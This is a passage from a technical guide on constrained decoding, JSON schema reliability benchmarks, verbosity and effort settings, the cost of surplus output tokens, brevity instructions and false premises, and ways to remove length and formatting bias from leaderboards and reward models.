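2. Find the tokens that could come next in a valid output, and mask the rest by setting their probabilities to zero.
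3. Renormalise, which means scaling up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Sample a token from those that remain, add it to the output and update the state.

If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and m(t) is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probability is:

p′(t) = m(t) × p(t) / Σ_v m(v) × p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the model's vocabulary. The table applies the formula to the first token of the shop's reply, using invented probabilities.

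| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Here | 0.55 | No | 0 |
| Code fence | 0.35 | No | 0 |
| `{` | 0.08 | Yes | 0.80 |
| `{"` | 0.02 | Yes | 0.20 |

The allowed tokens had a total probability of 0.10, so dividing each one's probability by 0.10 gives the last column. The grammar blocks the preamble or fence that the model would otherwise have started with 90% of the time. After the final closing brace, the grammar allows only white space or the end of the reply, so the model can't add a closing offer either.

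The allowed tokens change as the output grows. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) uses the example of an object with one numeric field, `value`. An opening brace is valid at the start but not after `{"val`, where the model must finish the field name.

OpenAI uses context-free grammars, which can describe structures nested to any depth, such as a web page made of sections that contain further sections. Some other systems use finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of states and so can't represent unlimited nesting. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* also describes compiling schemas into grammars, but Anthropic's service still rejects recursive schemas, which allow unlimited nesting.

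In 2024, OpenAI said that compiling a new schema took under 10 seconds for a typical schema and up to a minute for a complex one, with no delay on later requests. Anthropic stops compiling after 180 seconds and keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use. It also adds a system prompt that explains the expected format, which helps because masking can block invalid tokens but can't convey what the fields are for.

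Masking can also change the relative probabilities of valid answers. Suppose a field accepts only "yes" or "no", and that without constraints the model would write "yes" 30% of the time, "no" 10% and "not stated" 60%. Suppose also that the tokeniser splits "not" into "no" and "t". The first token is then "no" 70% of the time, and the mask allows it. The mask then forbids "t", so the output can only be "no". The software therefore receives "no" 70% of the time, although without the mask the model would write "yes" three times as often as "no".

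Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, give a similar hypothetical case in mathematics. A model starts to write 89,000, but the grammar forbids the comma, so the model writes 890000, a valid number that is ten times too large.

### Reliability figures

OpenAI reported in August 2024 that GPT-4's June 2023 version scored below 40% on the company's own test of complex schemas. Its new GPT-4o model scored 93% with training alone and 100% when constrained decoding was added. At a 93% success rate, 77% of 20-call chains would contain at least one failure.

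JSONSchemaBench, a harder and more public test, compares six constrained decoding systems on 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software. The next table shows the percentage of schemas for which each system produced valid output. The GitHub schemas have 10 to 30 fields in the easy set, 30 to 100 in the medium set and 100 to 500 in the hard set.

| Schemas | No constraint | Guidance | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Outlines | OpenAI |
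|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 95 | 89 |
| GitHub, easy | 65 | 86 | 75 | 79 | 59 | 29 |
| GitHub, medium | 38 | 69 | 57 | 52 | 29 | 12 |
| GitHub, hard | 13 | 41 | 39 | 28 | 3 | 9 |

All columns except OpenAI's use a small 2024 model, Llama 3.2 1B, so OpenAI's figures aren't directly comparable. They are low because OpenAI's service accepted few schemas. It accepted only 9% of the hard set, but its output was valid for all of those. Guidance accepted 60% and produced valid output for 41%, so it failed on almost a third of the schemas it had accepted. A developer can plan around a schema that the service rejects in advance, but invalid output from an accepted schema may appear only after the application has gone live.

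Some systems failed because they exceeded the limits of 40 seconds to compile the grammar and another 40 to generate the output. Others failed because they applied rules that were looser than the schema. Neither problem means that masking itself is unreliable. On a separate test suite covering 45 categories of schema features, Geng and colleagues found that XGrammar let through invalid output in 38 categories and Guidance in one. But XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only three categories, compared with 25 for Guidance.

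Constrained decoding needn't be slow. On the function-call schemas, Llama 3.1 8B took about 15 milliseconds per token without constraints, 30 with llama.cpp or Outlines, and 6 with Guidance. Guidance saves time by filling in text that the grammar fully determines, such as the rest of a field name, without running the model. Guidance did best on most measures in the paper, but the benchmark's code is in the Guidance project's repository, so an independent replication would be useful. The figures date from January 2025, and the systems may have changed since.

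The Structured Output Benchmark covers newer models and also checks whether the values are right. This table shows some of its results for Wikipedia passages, where the schema was in the prompt but not enforced.

| Model | Matches the schema, % | Individual values correct, % | Whole object correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.97 | 82.5 | 48.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4 | 80.9 | 45.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2 | 83.0 | 52.6 |
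| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.1 | 80.0 | 50.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8 | 69.3 | 37.6 |

For the first four models, wrong values are a much bigger problem than broken JSON. Preambles and fences can't account for much of the error, because six of the 21 models had no parsing failures on these passages and only two had failure rates of 2% or more.

The benchmark probably overstates the number of wrong values. It requires an exact match, so "United States" is marked wrong where the reference answer is "American", and a correct list in a different order loses marks. One sample schema has a free-text field for the model's reasoning. If the scoring treats that field like any other, a model can only get the whole object right by using the same words as the reference. Singh and colleagues work for the company that makes Interfaze-Beta, one of the tested models, although it didn't come first. The comparison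 was published in April 2026 and doesn't include the Claude 5 models.

A smaller test added schema enforcement for three models on 115 meeting transcripts. The share of valid output rose from 86% to 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77% to 87% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but fell from 87% to 81% for GPT-5.4. If enforcement worked as advertised, all three shares should have been close to 100%. Replies may have hit the benchmark's limit of 2,048 tokens, or the services may not have enforced every rule in the schemas. Developers who turn on enforcement should still validate the output.

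### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

Constrained decoding prevents preambles, but some of the text before an answer may be useful reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary prose answers with three kinds of structured output. From strictest to most relaxed, these were JSON mode, an unenforced instruction to use a particular format, and a prose answer that the model then converted to the format.

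"Let Me Speak Freely?" concluded that strict formats may hurt performance on reasoning tasks but help with classification. On DDXPlus, a set of medical diagnosis problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode, perhaps because the format limited it to the possible answers. For most models, writing an answer in prose and then converting it to the required format was almost as accurate as prose alone, although Llama 3 8B made some errors in the conversion. This suggests that the harm comes from restricting the model while it works on the problem.

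The company behind the Outlines library published a rebuttal by Will Kurt the same year. Geng and colleagues report that Kurt blamed the lower scores on inadequate prompts, too little context and badly designed schemas. They then used his prompts and set-up to test Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks: joining the last letters of several names, tracking objects that people swap, and school mathematics. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

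| System | Last letters | Swapped objects | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 50.7 | 52.6 | 80.1 |
| XGrammar | 51.2 | 52.7 | 83.7 |
| llama.cpp | 52.0 | 52.6 | 82.4 |
| Outlines | 53.3 | 53.0 | 81.6 |
| Guidance | 54.0 | 55.9 | 83.8 |

No constrained system did worse than the unconstrained model. Some of the differences are too small to mean much, but the results are evidence against the idea that masking generally damages reasoning. Constraints may have helped by preventing badly formatted answers, which would have counted as wrong.

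However, the two experiments test slightly different things. Tam and colleagues compared structured output with free prose. Geng and colleagues describe the output for all three tasks as a JSON object with a `reasoning` field followed by an `answer` field. If that includes the unconstrained runs, as it seems to, their test measures the effect of enforcing the format on a model that is already writing JSON, and can't show how much accuracy, if any, a model loses by writing JSON instead of prose.

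The order of the fields is another important difference in set-up. A model writes from left to right, so it can work through the problem before answering only if `reasoning` comes before `answer`. JSON mode doesn't enforce this order, so a vague prompt could lead the model to answer before reasoning, and the lower accuracy would then look like an effect of JSON. A schema problem like this would support Kurt's side of the argument.

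Developers can still get the order wrong by accident. Anthropic puts required fields before optional ones, regardless of their order in the schema. If a developer makes `answer` required and `reasoning` optional, the answer comes before the reasoning.

Advice about reasoning fields has also changed. In 2024, OpenAI suggested a separate field for reasoning steps, using the example of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Anthropic now warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may cause Claude to refuse, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. Anthropic's newer models can reason in a separate thinking stage before the JSON begins. This resembles answering in prose and then converting the answer, so it should avoid most of the harm, at least when the model uses the stage. Anthropic says most of its models skip it on questions that are easy for them.

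The enforcement test by Singh and colleagues helps only a little with this dispute. Enforcement changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points, but the task was to find facts in a transcript, with reasoning off or minimal. A better test for current models would compare prose, unenforced JSON and enforced JSON on hard problems, with the same prompt and room for reasoning in each. Until someone runs one, it makes sense to use strict formats freely for classification and to let the model reason first on anything difficult.

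### What a valid schema can't ensure

The largest gap is in getting the values right. In one meeting transcript from the Structured Output Benchmark, the target market was aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35". The field was present and had the right type, so no schema check could catch the mistake. Catching it requires comparing the value with the source.

A schema can also cause errors by leaving no way to indicate that information is missing. If `due_date` must be a date and the meeting notes don't mention one, the only valid output is an invented date. OpenAI's sample schema for meeting notes avoids this by allowing `null` for the due date and the person responsible. The yes-or-no field described earlier could include "not stated" as a third option for the same reason.

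Programs that parse model output also need to handle refusals. When OpenAI's model refuses a request, the API puts the refusal in a separate field that a program can check. Anthropic's API lets the refusal override the schema and marks the reply with a stop reason of "refusal". The request still returns the usual success code, so a program that checks only that code may try to parse the refusal as data.

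Chat habits can also move inside the fields. A schema that asks for a string called `code` would accept this:

    {"code": "Sure! Here's the code:\n```python\ns.split()\n```"}

The JSON parser accepts a string field that contains a preamble or code fence along with the code. If the program then saves that field as a Python file, it gets the same syntax error it would have gotten without a schema. Adding a second field for comments might help by giving the model somewhere else to put them. The schema could also require the string to match a pattern, though few patterns can separate all valid code from all chat.

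A schema often can't keep the text short either. Anthropic's service doesn't enforce minimum or maximum string lengths. Its software development kits usually move these limits into the field's description, where the model can read them, and some kits check the finished reply against the original schema. A reply can therefore satisfy the grammar but exceed the limit and fail the final check, after the developer has paid for it. The service also doesn't guarantee capitalisation, so if the schema lists "Refund request" as a category, Claude may return "Refund Request", and a program that requires an exact match won't recognise it.

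Constrained decoding ensures that each new token is allowed, but not that the model finishes its reply. A reply that hits its token limit stops there, perhaps in the middle of a word. Suppose the limit is 1,000 tokens and a shop wants 50 orders in one reply. At 18 tokens each, the orders take 900 tokens and fit. If the model adds a polite 10-token note to every order, they need 1,400, and the reply stops partway through the 36th. The parser then reports an error, even though every token was valid.

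Code that repairs broken JSON can make this worse by adding the missing brackets, which would produce a valid list of 35 orders with no sign that 15 more are missing. It is safer to check the stop reason before parsing. If the model ran out of tokens, the program can ask again with a higher limit or split the orders into smaller batches.

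## Length settings, brevity instructions and the cost of tokens

The token limit that cut off the shop's list of orders is one of four controls over how much a model writes. Developers can easily confuse the four, partly because lowering any of them can reduce the bill.

| Control | Example | What it does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard token limit | `max_output_tokens: 120` | Stops generation at the limit | The reply ends in mid-sentence |
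| Verbosity setting | `verbosity: "low"` | Makes a shorter answer more likely | Nothing guarantees a maximum length |
| Reasoning-effort setting | `effort: "low"` | Mainly reduces the hidden work behind an answer | The answer gets worse but no shorter |
| Written instruction | "Answer in two sentences" | Changes the length and content of the visible answer | The model ignores it, or leaves out something the reader needs |

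A hard token limit caps the cost of a response but doesn't make the model concise, so OpenAI's help page on response length pairs the limit with a written instruction. One sample request asks GPT-5 for a summary of about 80 words and sets a limit of 120 tokens. At the usual rough rate of four tokens to three words, the summary needs about 107 tokens, just under the limit.

However, hidden reasoning also counts towards the limit, and GPT-5 reasons before it answers unless the developer turns down its reasoning effort. The sample request could use up its 120 tokens before the summary begins. Docker, which makes developer tools, guards against this in its own agent by automatically raising the limit for small internal jobs, such as writing a title, so that it leaves room for the visible text.

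OpenAI also suggests stop sequences, which are strings that end generation as soon as the model writes them. The string "6." ends a numbered list after five items, but it would also cut off a reply at the price "$16.50". Asking for exactly five options avoids that problem.

### Low, medium and high verbosity

OpenAI introduced its verbosity setting with GPT-5 in August 2025. The values are low, medium (the default) and high. An explicit instruction overrides the setting, so a request for a five-paragraph essay should always produce five paragraphs, although their length may vary. Cursor relied on this when it set verbosity to low but asked for detailed code.

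At launch, OpenAI showed three answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The low answer is a single paragraph of 87 words. The medium answer adds a bulleted list. The high answer has about 270 words, mostly in labelled lists, and adds points about haze, sunglasses and Mars. The setting can change the formatting as well as the length. Even the low answer explains red sunsets and why the sky isn't violet, which the question didn't ask.

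The only published token counts come from a short demonstration in which OpenAI ran GPT-5 mini once at each setting.

| Prompt | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poem about a boy and his first dog | 560 | 849 | 1,288 |
| A Python program that sorts a million numbers | 575 | 943 | 2,381 |

OpenAI describes the poem's growth as roughly linear, though each step multiplies the token count by about 1.5. For the program, the step from medium to high multiplies the token count by 2.5. Each setting was run only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

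The counts also seem to include hidden reasoning. The low-verbosity program is under 400 characters, probably fewer than 150 tokens, so most of the 575 tokens counted must not be part of the visible program. The visible reply at the high setting is roughly ten times as long, but its token count is only about four times as high. A developer who lowers verbosity should expect the bill to shrink less than the text does.

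In *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off behaves as if verbosity were medium when it is set to low. Another user disagrees and claims that the model receives low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 5 on a ten-point scale. The scale is unverified, but if it is right, low and medium are close together, and a few short answers might look the same at either setting. Running the same prompts many times at each setting would show whether there is a fault.

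Long answers were still a problem for some customers after the setting became available. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* lists overly verbose output as a recurring issue among the hundreds of startups the company had worked with.

### What current models offer

OpenAI still recommended the verbosity setting for GPT-5.5 and said that low was often a better starting point for concise responses. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide to its newest models, doesn't list the setting among either the recommended controls or the unsupported parameters. OpenAI's help page describes it as a control for GPT-5 models only. Developers who move to GPT-6 may want to check whether the setting still has any effect.

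Anthropic offers an effort setting with up to five levels, from low to max. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as a signal rather than a strict budget, and says it affects all the tokens in a response, including the visible text. But in its advice on particular models, Anthropic says effort "barely changes" the length of replies from Claude Fable 5.2 and doesn't reliably shorten those from Claude Opus 5. A developer who lowers effort to get a shorter answer from these models may get a less careful answer of the same length.

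Opus 5's replies to users are longer by default than those of earlier Opus models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* lists verbosity among the behaviours that most often need adjusting. In the guide's Chinese edition, Anthropic says that a short written instruction works. Its sample asks for focused, brief replies with short caveats and most of the space given to the main answer.

Anthropic's `max_tokens` setting is a hard limit on thinking and visible text combined. The company recommends setting it to 128,000 for coding agents that use Claude Sonnet 5.5. That is far more than any sensible reply to a user would need, so at that size the limit is a safety margin and does not affect style.

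Google also leaves the length of Gemini 3's replies largely to the prompt. The Gemini API has a separate limit on output tokens, and Gemini 3 has a setting for how much the model thinks.

### From sentence counts to style prompts

The GPT-5.2 guide contains OpenAI's most explicit length rules. It sets a general limit of three to six sentences or five bullets, and a limit of two sentences for yes-or-no questions that need a short explanation. It also tells the model to use compact bullets instead of long narrative paragraphs, and not to rephrase the user's request unless that changes the meaning.

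OpenAI presents these numbers as an example to adjust. The same guide ends with a sample prompt instructing a research agent to write very detailed, long answers unless the request is extremely simple. The agent should also include related material that the user didn't request, but not ask follow-up questions at the end. The rules therefore suit particular products and aren't a general standard for good answers.

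OpenAI's GPT-6 guide replaces sentence counts with descriptions of style. According to the guide, GPT-6 Astra tends to write detailed, formatted responses and uses lists and tables to make them easy to scan. For applications that need less formatting, the sample prompt asks for clear, concise paragraphs and allows lists only for items that are parallel, sequential or easier to compare in a list. Another prompt bans stock phrases and closing summaries.

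This nearly reverses the earlier formatting advice. A developer who carries the GPT-5.2 rules over to Astra would ask for compact bullets from a model that already uses many. OpenAI warns that Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in project files, so old rules may have a stronger effect than they used to.

Sentence limits are useful because software can check them more easily than it can judge whether each paragraph develops one main idea. But a model can meet a sentence limit by writing very long sentences or by cutting an important caveat.

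### The cost of surplus tokens

In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave a price of $50 per million output tokens and $10 per million input tokens. Suppose that an application makes a million calls, and that each reply contains 300 tokens nobody needs:

300 tokens × 1,000,000 calls = 300 million tokens

300 × $50 = $15,000

The same surplus would cost $6,000 with a model priced at $20 per million output tokens, and $3,000 at GPT-5's launch price of $10. OpenAI charges half the standard Astra rate for batch jobs and double for its fast mode, so the Astra figure could range from $7,500 to $30,000.

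The surplus may cost money again later. To continue a conversation, a model needs the earlier messages as input, including its own old replies. If a conversation has n replies with s surplus tokens each, the model reads the first reply's surplus n − 1 more times, the second's n − 2 times, and so on:

reread tokens = s × n(n − 1)/2

If the million calls are 100,000 conversations of ten replies each, every conversation contains 3,000 surplus tokens. The model rereads the earlier replies each time it writes a new one, so those tokens add 13,500 input tokens per conversation. Across all the conversations, this adds $13,500 to the original $15,000 at the full input price. At that price, rereading the surplus tokens costs more than writing them when a conversation has more than 11 replies.

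Caching reduces this cost. The provider temporarily stores text it has already processed and charges less to reuse it. On Astra, storing text costs $12.50 per million tokens, and each reuse costs $1 per million. If the provider stores every old reply once and then reuses it, rereading the surplus costs about $4,500 instead of $13,500.

Long sessions can also trigger a higher price. When a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and multiplies the output price by 1.5 for the whole request. An uncached prompt of exactly 272,000 tokens costs $2.72, and one more token raises that to $5.44. Hours of narration from a coding agent could push a session over the threshold.

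Surplus text also takes time to generate. At 60 tokens a second, for example, 300 extra tokens take five seconds. Chat windows usually show the words as the model writes them, so a reader who gets the answer first doesn't have to wait for the rest. A program that needs the complete reply has to wait for all of it, and over a chain of 20 such calls the delay adds up to 100 seconds.

The time a person spends reading the output may cost far more than the tokens. Three hundred extra tokens are about 225 words, which take 54 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. For someone who earns $40 an hour, that time costs 60 cents, compared with 1.5 cents for the tokens. Skimming reduces the difference, but the reader would have to skip almost all the extra text to eliminate it.

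### Who pays for long answers

A company that charges by the token earns more when its models write more. The $15,000 that the developer wastes is revenue for the company. Longer hidden reasoning also brings in more revenue, and customers can't easily judge whether those extra tokens were useful.

Competition, however, pushes sellers to reduce token use, because customers compare bills. OpenAI advertised that GPT-5 used 22% fewer output tokens than o3 on SWE-bench Verified at high reasoning effort. It also says that Astra's estimated cost per task in several evaluations was lower than that of earlier models, despite a higher price per token. These are OpenAI's own figures, but cost per completed task is the right comparison, because a model with a lower price per token may not be cheaper to use if it writes three times as much.

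With a fixed-price subscription, the seller pays for extra tokens until the customer reaches a usage limit, after which the customer loses access. InfoQ (2026) reports an example from Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code. If a user leaves a 900,000-token session idle for an hour, the stored text expires. The model then has to process everything again when the user sends the next message, which uses a significant part of the user's allowance, especially on the cheaper Pro plan.

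These incentives don't show why a company made a particular change. OpenAI reduced long and bullet-heavy answers from GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT, which it sells largely by subscription, and the API, which it sells by the token. Anthropic sells subscriptions too, yet Opus 5 writes longer replies than its predecessors. A change in training affects every product that uses the model, so a company can't tailor it to one pricing scheme. A system prompt can apply to just one product, so it is a better place to look for the influence of pricing, but users may simply want shorter answers there.

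### Brevity and false premises

Instructions to be brief can make some answers less accurate. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), mostly from the AI-testing company Giskard, tested 17 models that don't reason before answering. They used questions in English, French and Spanish, with 876 taken from satire and other unreliable sources and 679 from news reports and Wikipedia. Some system prompts were neutral, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", and others requested a short answer, such as "Answer the question briefly". The team used several versions of each so that the result wouldn't depend on one phrase.

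Requests for brevity significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models tested, by up to 20%, and had no significant effect on the other six. Three of the tested models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also judged the answers by majority vote.

One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party wins the elections. The premise comes from a satirical story, but one model named Italy and described a secret agreement between the two governments. In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Giskard argues that a model under pressure to be brief accepts the premise because an effective rebuttal usually needs more words than a false answer.

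That explanation is plausible but incomplete, since a correct answer such as "No country; that story was satire" is only six words long. Perhaps a request for a few words implies that the user wants a name, which makes the model less likely to point out that there isn't one. The judges may also have undervalued short but correct rebuttals, since language models often favour longer answers. Le Jeune and colleagues checked about 100 outputs from each task by hand, which reduces this risk. One could test the first possibility by telling the model, in the brief prompt, to point out any false premise.

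The result may not apply to current models. Giskard tested newer ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for the second edition of its benchmark. In *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, Berenstein (2025) reports that reasoning models were better at debunking claims that users stated explicitly, but no better at resisting false premises hidden in a question, so that weakness remained at the end of 2025. The article doesn't report a new comparison of brief and neutral prompts, so it isn't clear whether brevity still makes the weakness worse.

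### The Claude Code length limit

In April 2026, Anthropic found that a brevity instruction had lowered the quality of Claude Code's work. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be verbose, which made it better at hard problems but produced more output tokens, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic had therefore added a rule to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

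Anthropic found no problem in several weeks of internal testing and released the rule with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. After users complained about Claude Code in general, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the rule on 20 April.

A 3% drop on one unnamed evaluation is modest evidence. Anthropic gives no sample size or margin of error, and it says the damage came from the rule in combination with other prompt changes. But the drop appeared in two models, and Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate a fault in its own product.

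It isn't clear how the rule caused the damage. The text between tool calls may have helped the model plan its next step, so a limit of 25 words could have removed useful planning along with the narration. OpenAI's advice that progress messages help GPT-5 when it reasons very little is consistent with this. The exception for tasks that require more detail applied only to the final response, so the text between tool calls was still limited.

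### Shorter answers and shorter reasoning

The length limit was one of three changes that caused the complaints, and it was in effect for only four days. The other two changes affected the model's reasoning.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | What it reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | The amount of reasoning |
| A bug that kept clearing old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | The reasoning that the model could refer back to |
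| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | The visible text |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because the program sometimes took so long to respond that it appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks. Users then reported that Claude Code seemed less capable. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people kept the default, so Anthropic changed it back to high. Complaints from March could not have been about the length limit, which didn't exist yet.

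The bug came from an attempt to save tokens. When a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, since the stored text had expired anyway, but it kept deleting older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive because it had lost the record of why it made its earlier choices. The deletions also prevented the cache from working, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

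Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and tests the effect of individual lines. By July 2026, it had removed over 80% of that prompt for its more advanced models, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Other developers can test length rules in the same way on a small scale by running their own tasks with and without each rule and counting wrong answers as well as tokens.

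## Removing length and formatting bias from evaluation and training

A company that wants its model to rank well has a reason to train it for whatever wins votes. In April 2025, the operators of Chatbot Arena said that a version of Llama 4 Maverick on the site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They promised to add the publicly available version and update their policies, but didn't say how Meta had customised the model. If voters favour long answers and lists, a model trained for their votes will probably write more of both, so the leaderboard needs correcting as well as the reward model.

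### AlpacaEval at equal length

In ordinary AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins. A length-controlled version followed in 2024. It fits a regression to GPT-4's choices, then uses it to estimate what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. Without its other terms, the regression is:

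P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid( a + φ × tanh(d / s) )

Here d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The term a covers everything else that makes the model better or worse. Setting d to zero removes the length term and leaves sigmoid(a).

Suppose a is 0, φ is 0.8, and the model's answers are all one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the model wins 65% of comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate is 50%. Tanh levels off at 1, so padding could not raise the ordinary win rate above 69% in this example.

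"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" reports that controlling for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that GPT-4, as the judge, had favored longer answers more than human voters did. The corrected score may still be biased toward length, because the Arena ranking wasn't adjusted for length at the time.

Researchers now use the length-controlled score mainly to compare training methods. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) reports it next to the ordinary win rate, so readers can see how much of a gain depends on the correction.

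### Style control in Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, the Arena's operators, then called LMSYS, applied the same idea to human votes. An ordinary Arena score is the strength, θ, that best explains a model's wins and losses under the Bradley-Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four terms for style:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid( θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

The four features are the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. For each feature f, the difference z is a normalised version of:

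(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

Dividing by the sum measures the difference relative to the total, so a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients, γ, together. The style-controlled ranking then uses only the strengths, which is equivalent to setting every style difference to zero.

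| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Between two equally strong models, one with a one-unit lead in normalised length has a 56% chance of winning, and one with a one-unit lead in lists has about a 51% chance. The sum of the three Markdown coefficients falls from 0.211 to 0.074 when length is added to the regression. So about two-thirds of the apparent effect of formatting arises because heavily formatted answers are also longer.

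Small coefficients can change a model's rank a lot when many models have similar scores. Five models originally shared sixth place in LMSYS's overall table. With style control, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came 4th, Llama 3.1 405B 6th, Gemini 1.5 Flash 9th, GPT-4o-mini 11th and Grok-2-mini 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, while ChatGPT-4o stayed first.

LMSYS points out that the analysis is observational. A model that shows its working on a hard problem writes a longer answer and probably a better one, and the regression may count some of that quality as an effect of length. The formula also covers only the features on its list, so a developer could still raise a model's score with tables or flattering openings.

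### How leaderboards use the method now

The list of style features has grown since 2024. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and a five-step scale of tone from very negative to very positive, although Arena warns that a positive tone may correlate with better answers for reasons the regression doesn't account for. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard with its own style control.

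According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores by default in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on chat answers. Since style coefficients from one kind of product didn't suit another even on the same website, coefficients from a chat window are even less likely to suit a phone call.

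In May 2026, Arena added two terms to the same kind of regression, each correcting a bias unrelated to length. When a battle came in the middle of an ordinary conversation, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

Arena relies less on votes to evaluate agents. Its Agent Arena leaderboard, which opened in June 2026, uses signals such as whether users download the files an agent produces, express disapproval or make it try again. Bold headings seem less likely to influence these signals than votes, although a user may still download a summary file they didn't need.

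### Separate scores for quality and length

Correcting a leaderboard for length and formatting bias only changes how finished models rank. To change a model's answers, developers have to correct the reward or the preference data used to train it.

A reward model normally ends in a layer, called a head, that turns its internal numbers into one score. ODIN, a method from 2024, has two heads, one for quality and one for length, and uses only the quality score when it trains the language model. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, build on this design. To separate the heads, they add this quantity to the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

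| corr(quality score, length) | − corr(length score, length)

The first term pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards 0, and the second pushes the length score's correlation towards 1. Another term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles so that the heads rely on different information.

In tests by Bu and colleagues on the WebGPT data, ODIN cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.51 to −0.07, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 62.2% to 57.9%. A language model trained with ODIN wrote answers averaging 206 tokens, compared with 261 for one trained with the ordinary reward model. The two models' answers were about equally good, with GPT-4o preferring the ODIN model's answer in 28% of comparisons and the other model's in 31%.

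ODIN did worse in tests by Kim and colleagues, where it halved answer length but the win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 28% to 11%. Both teams were promoting rival methods, and Kim's team rebuilt ODIN on a smaller base model than the original, so these results may understate what it can do.

### Subtracting the bias afterwards

Separate heads require a new reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of an existing one. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

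r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + b(|y|)

where |y| is the length of answer y in characters. To estimate b, they take a large batch of answers that the model has already scored and average the scores of answers with similar lengths.

Suppose answer A has 1,200 characters and scores 3.4, while answer B has 600 characters and scores 3.0. If answers of around 1,200 characters average 2.9 and those of around 600 average 2.2, length accounts for a lead of 0.7. A leads by only 0.4, so its corrected margin is −0.3 and B ranks higher.

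The result of simply averaging scores across answers of similar length depends on how wide a range of lengths counts as similar. The team prefers to fit a line around each length, giving more weight to the answers closest to that length and less to outliers. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on a single processor.

They tested the correction on 33 reward models with RewardBench, where a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. The results are in percentage points.

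| Correction | Average gain | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty for each character | 2.18 | 5.97 | −1.76 |
| Average of similar lengths | 2.93 | 9.01 | −1.03 |
| Weighted line | 3.11 | 9.22 | −1.02 |

The crude penalty of 0.001 points per character achieves 70% of the average gain. But the more elaborate method adapts to each reward model. It makes large changes to strongly biased ones and barely changes the others, whereas a fixed penalty applies even to a reward model that already prefers short answers.

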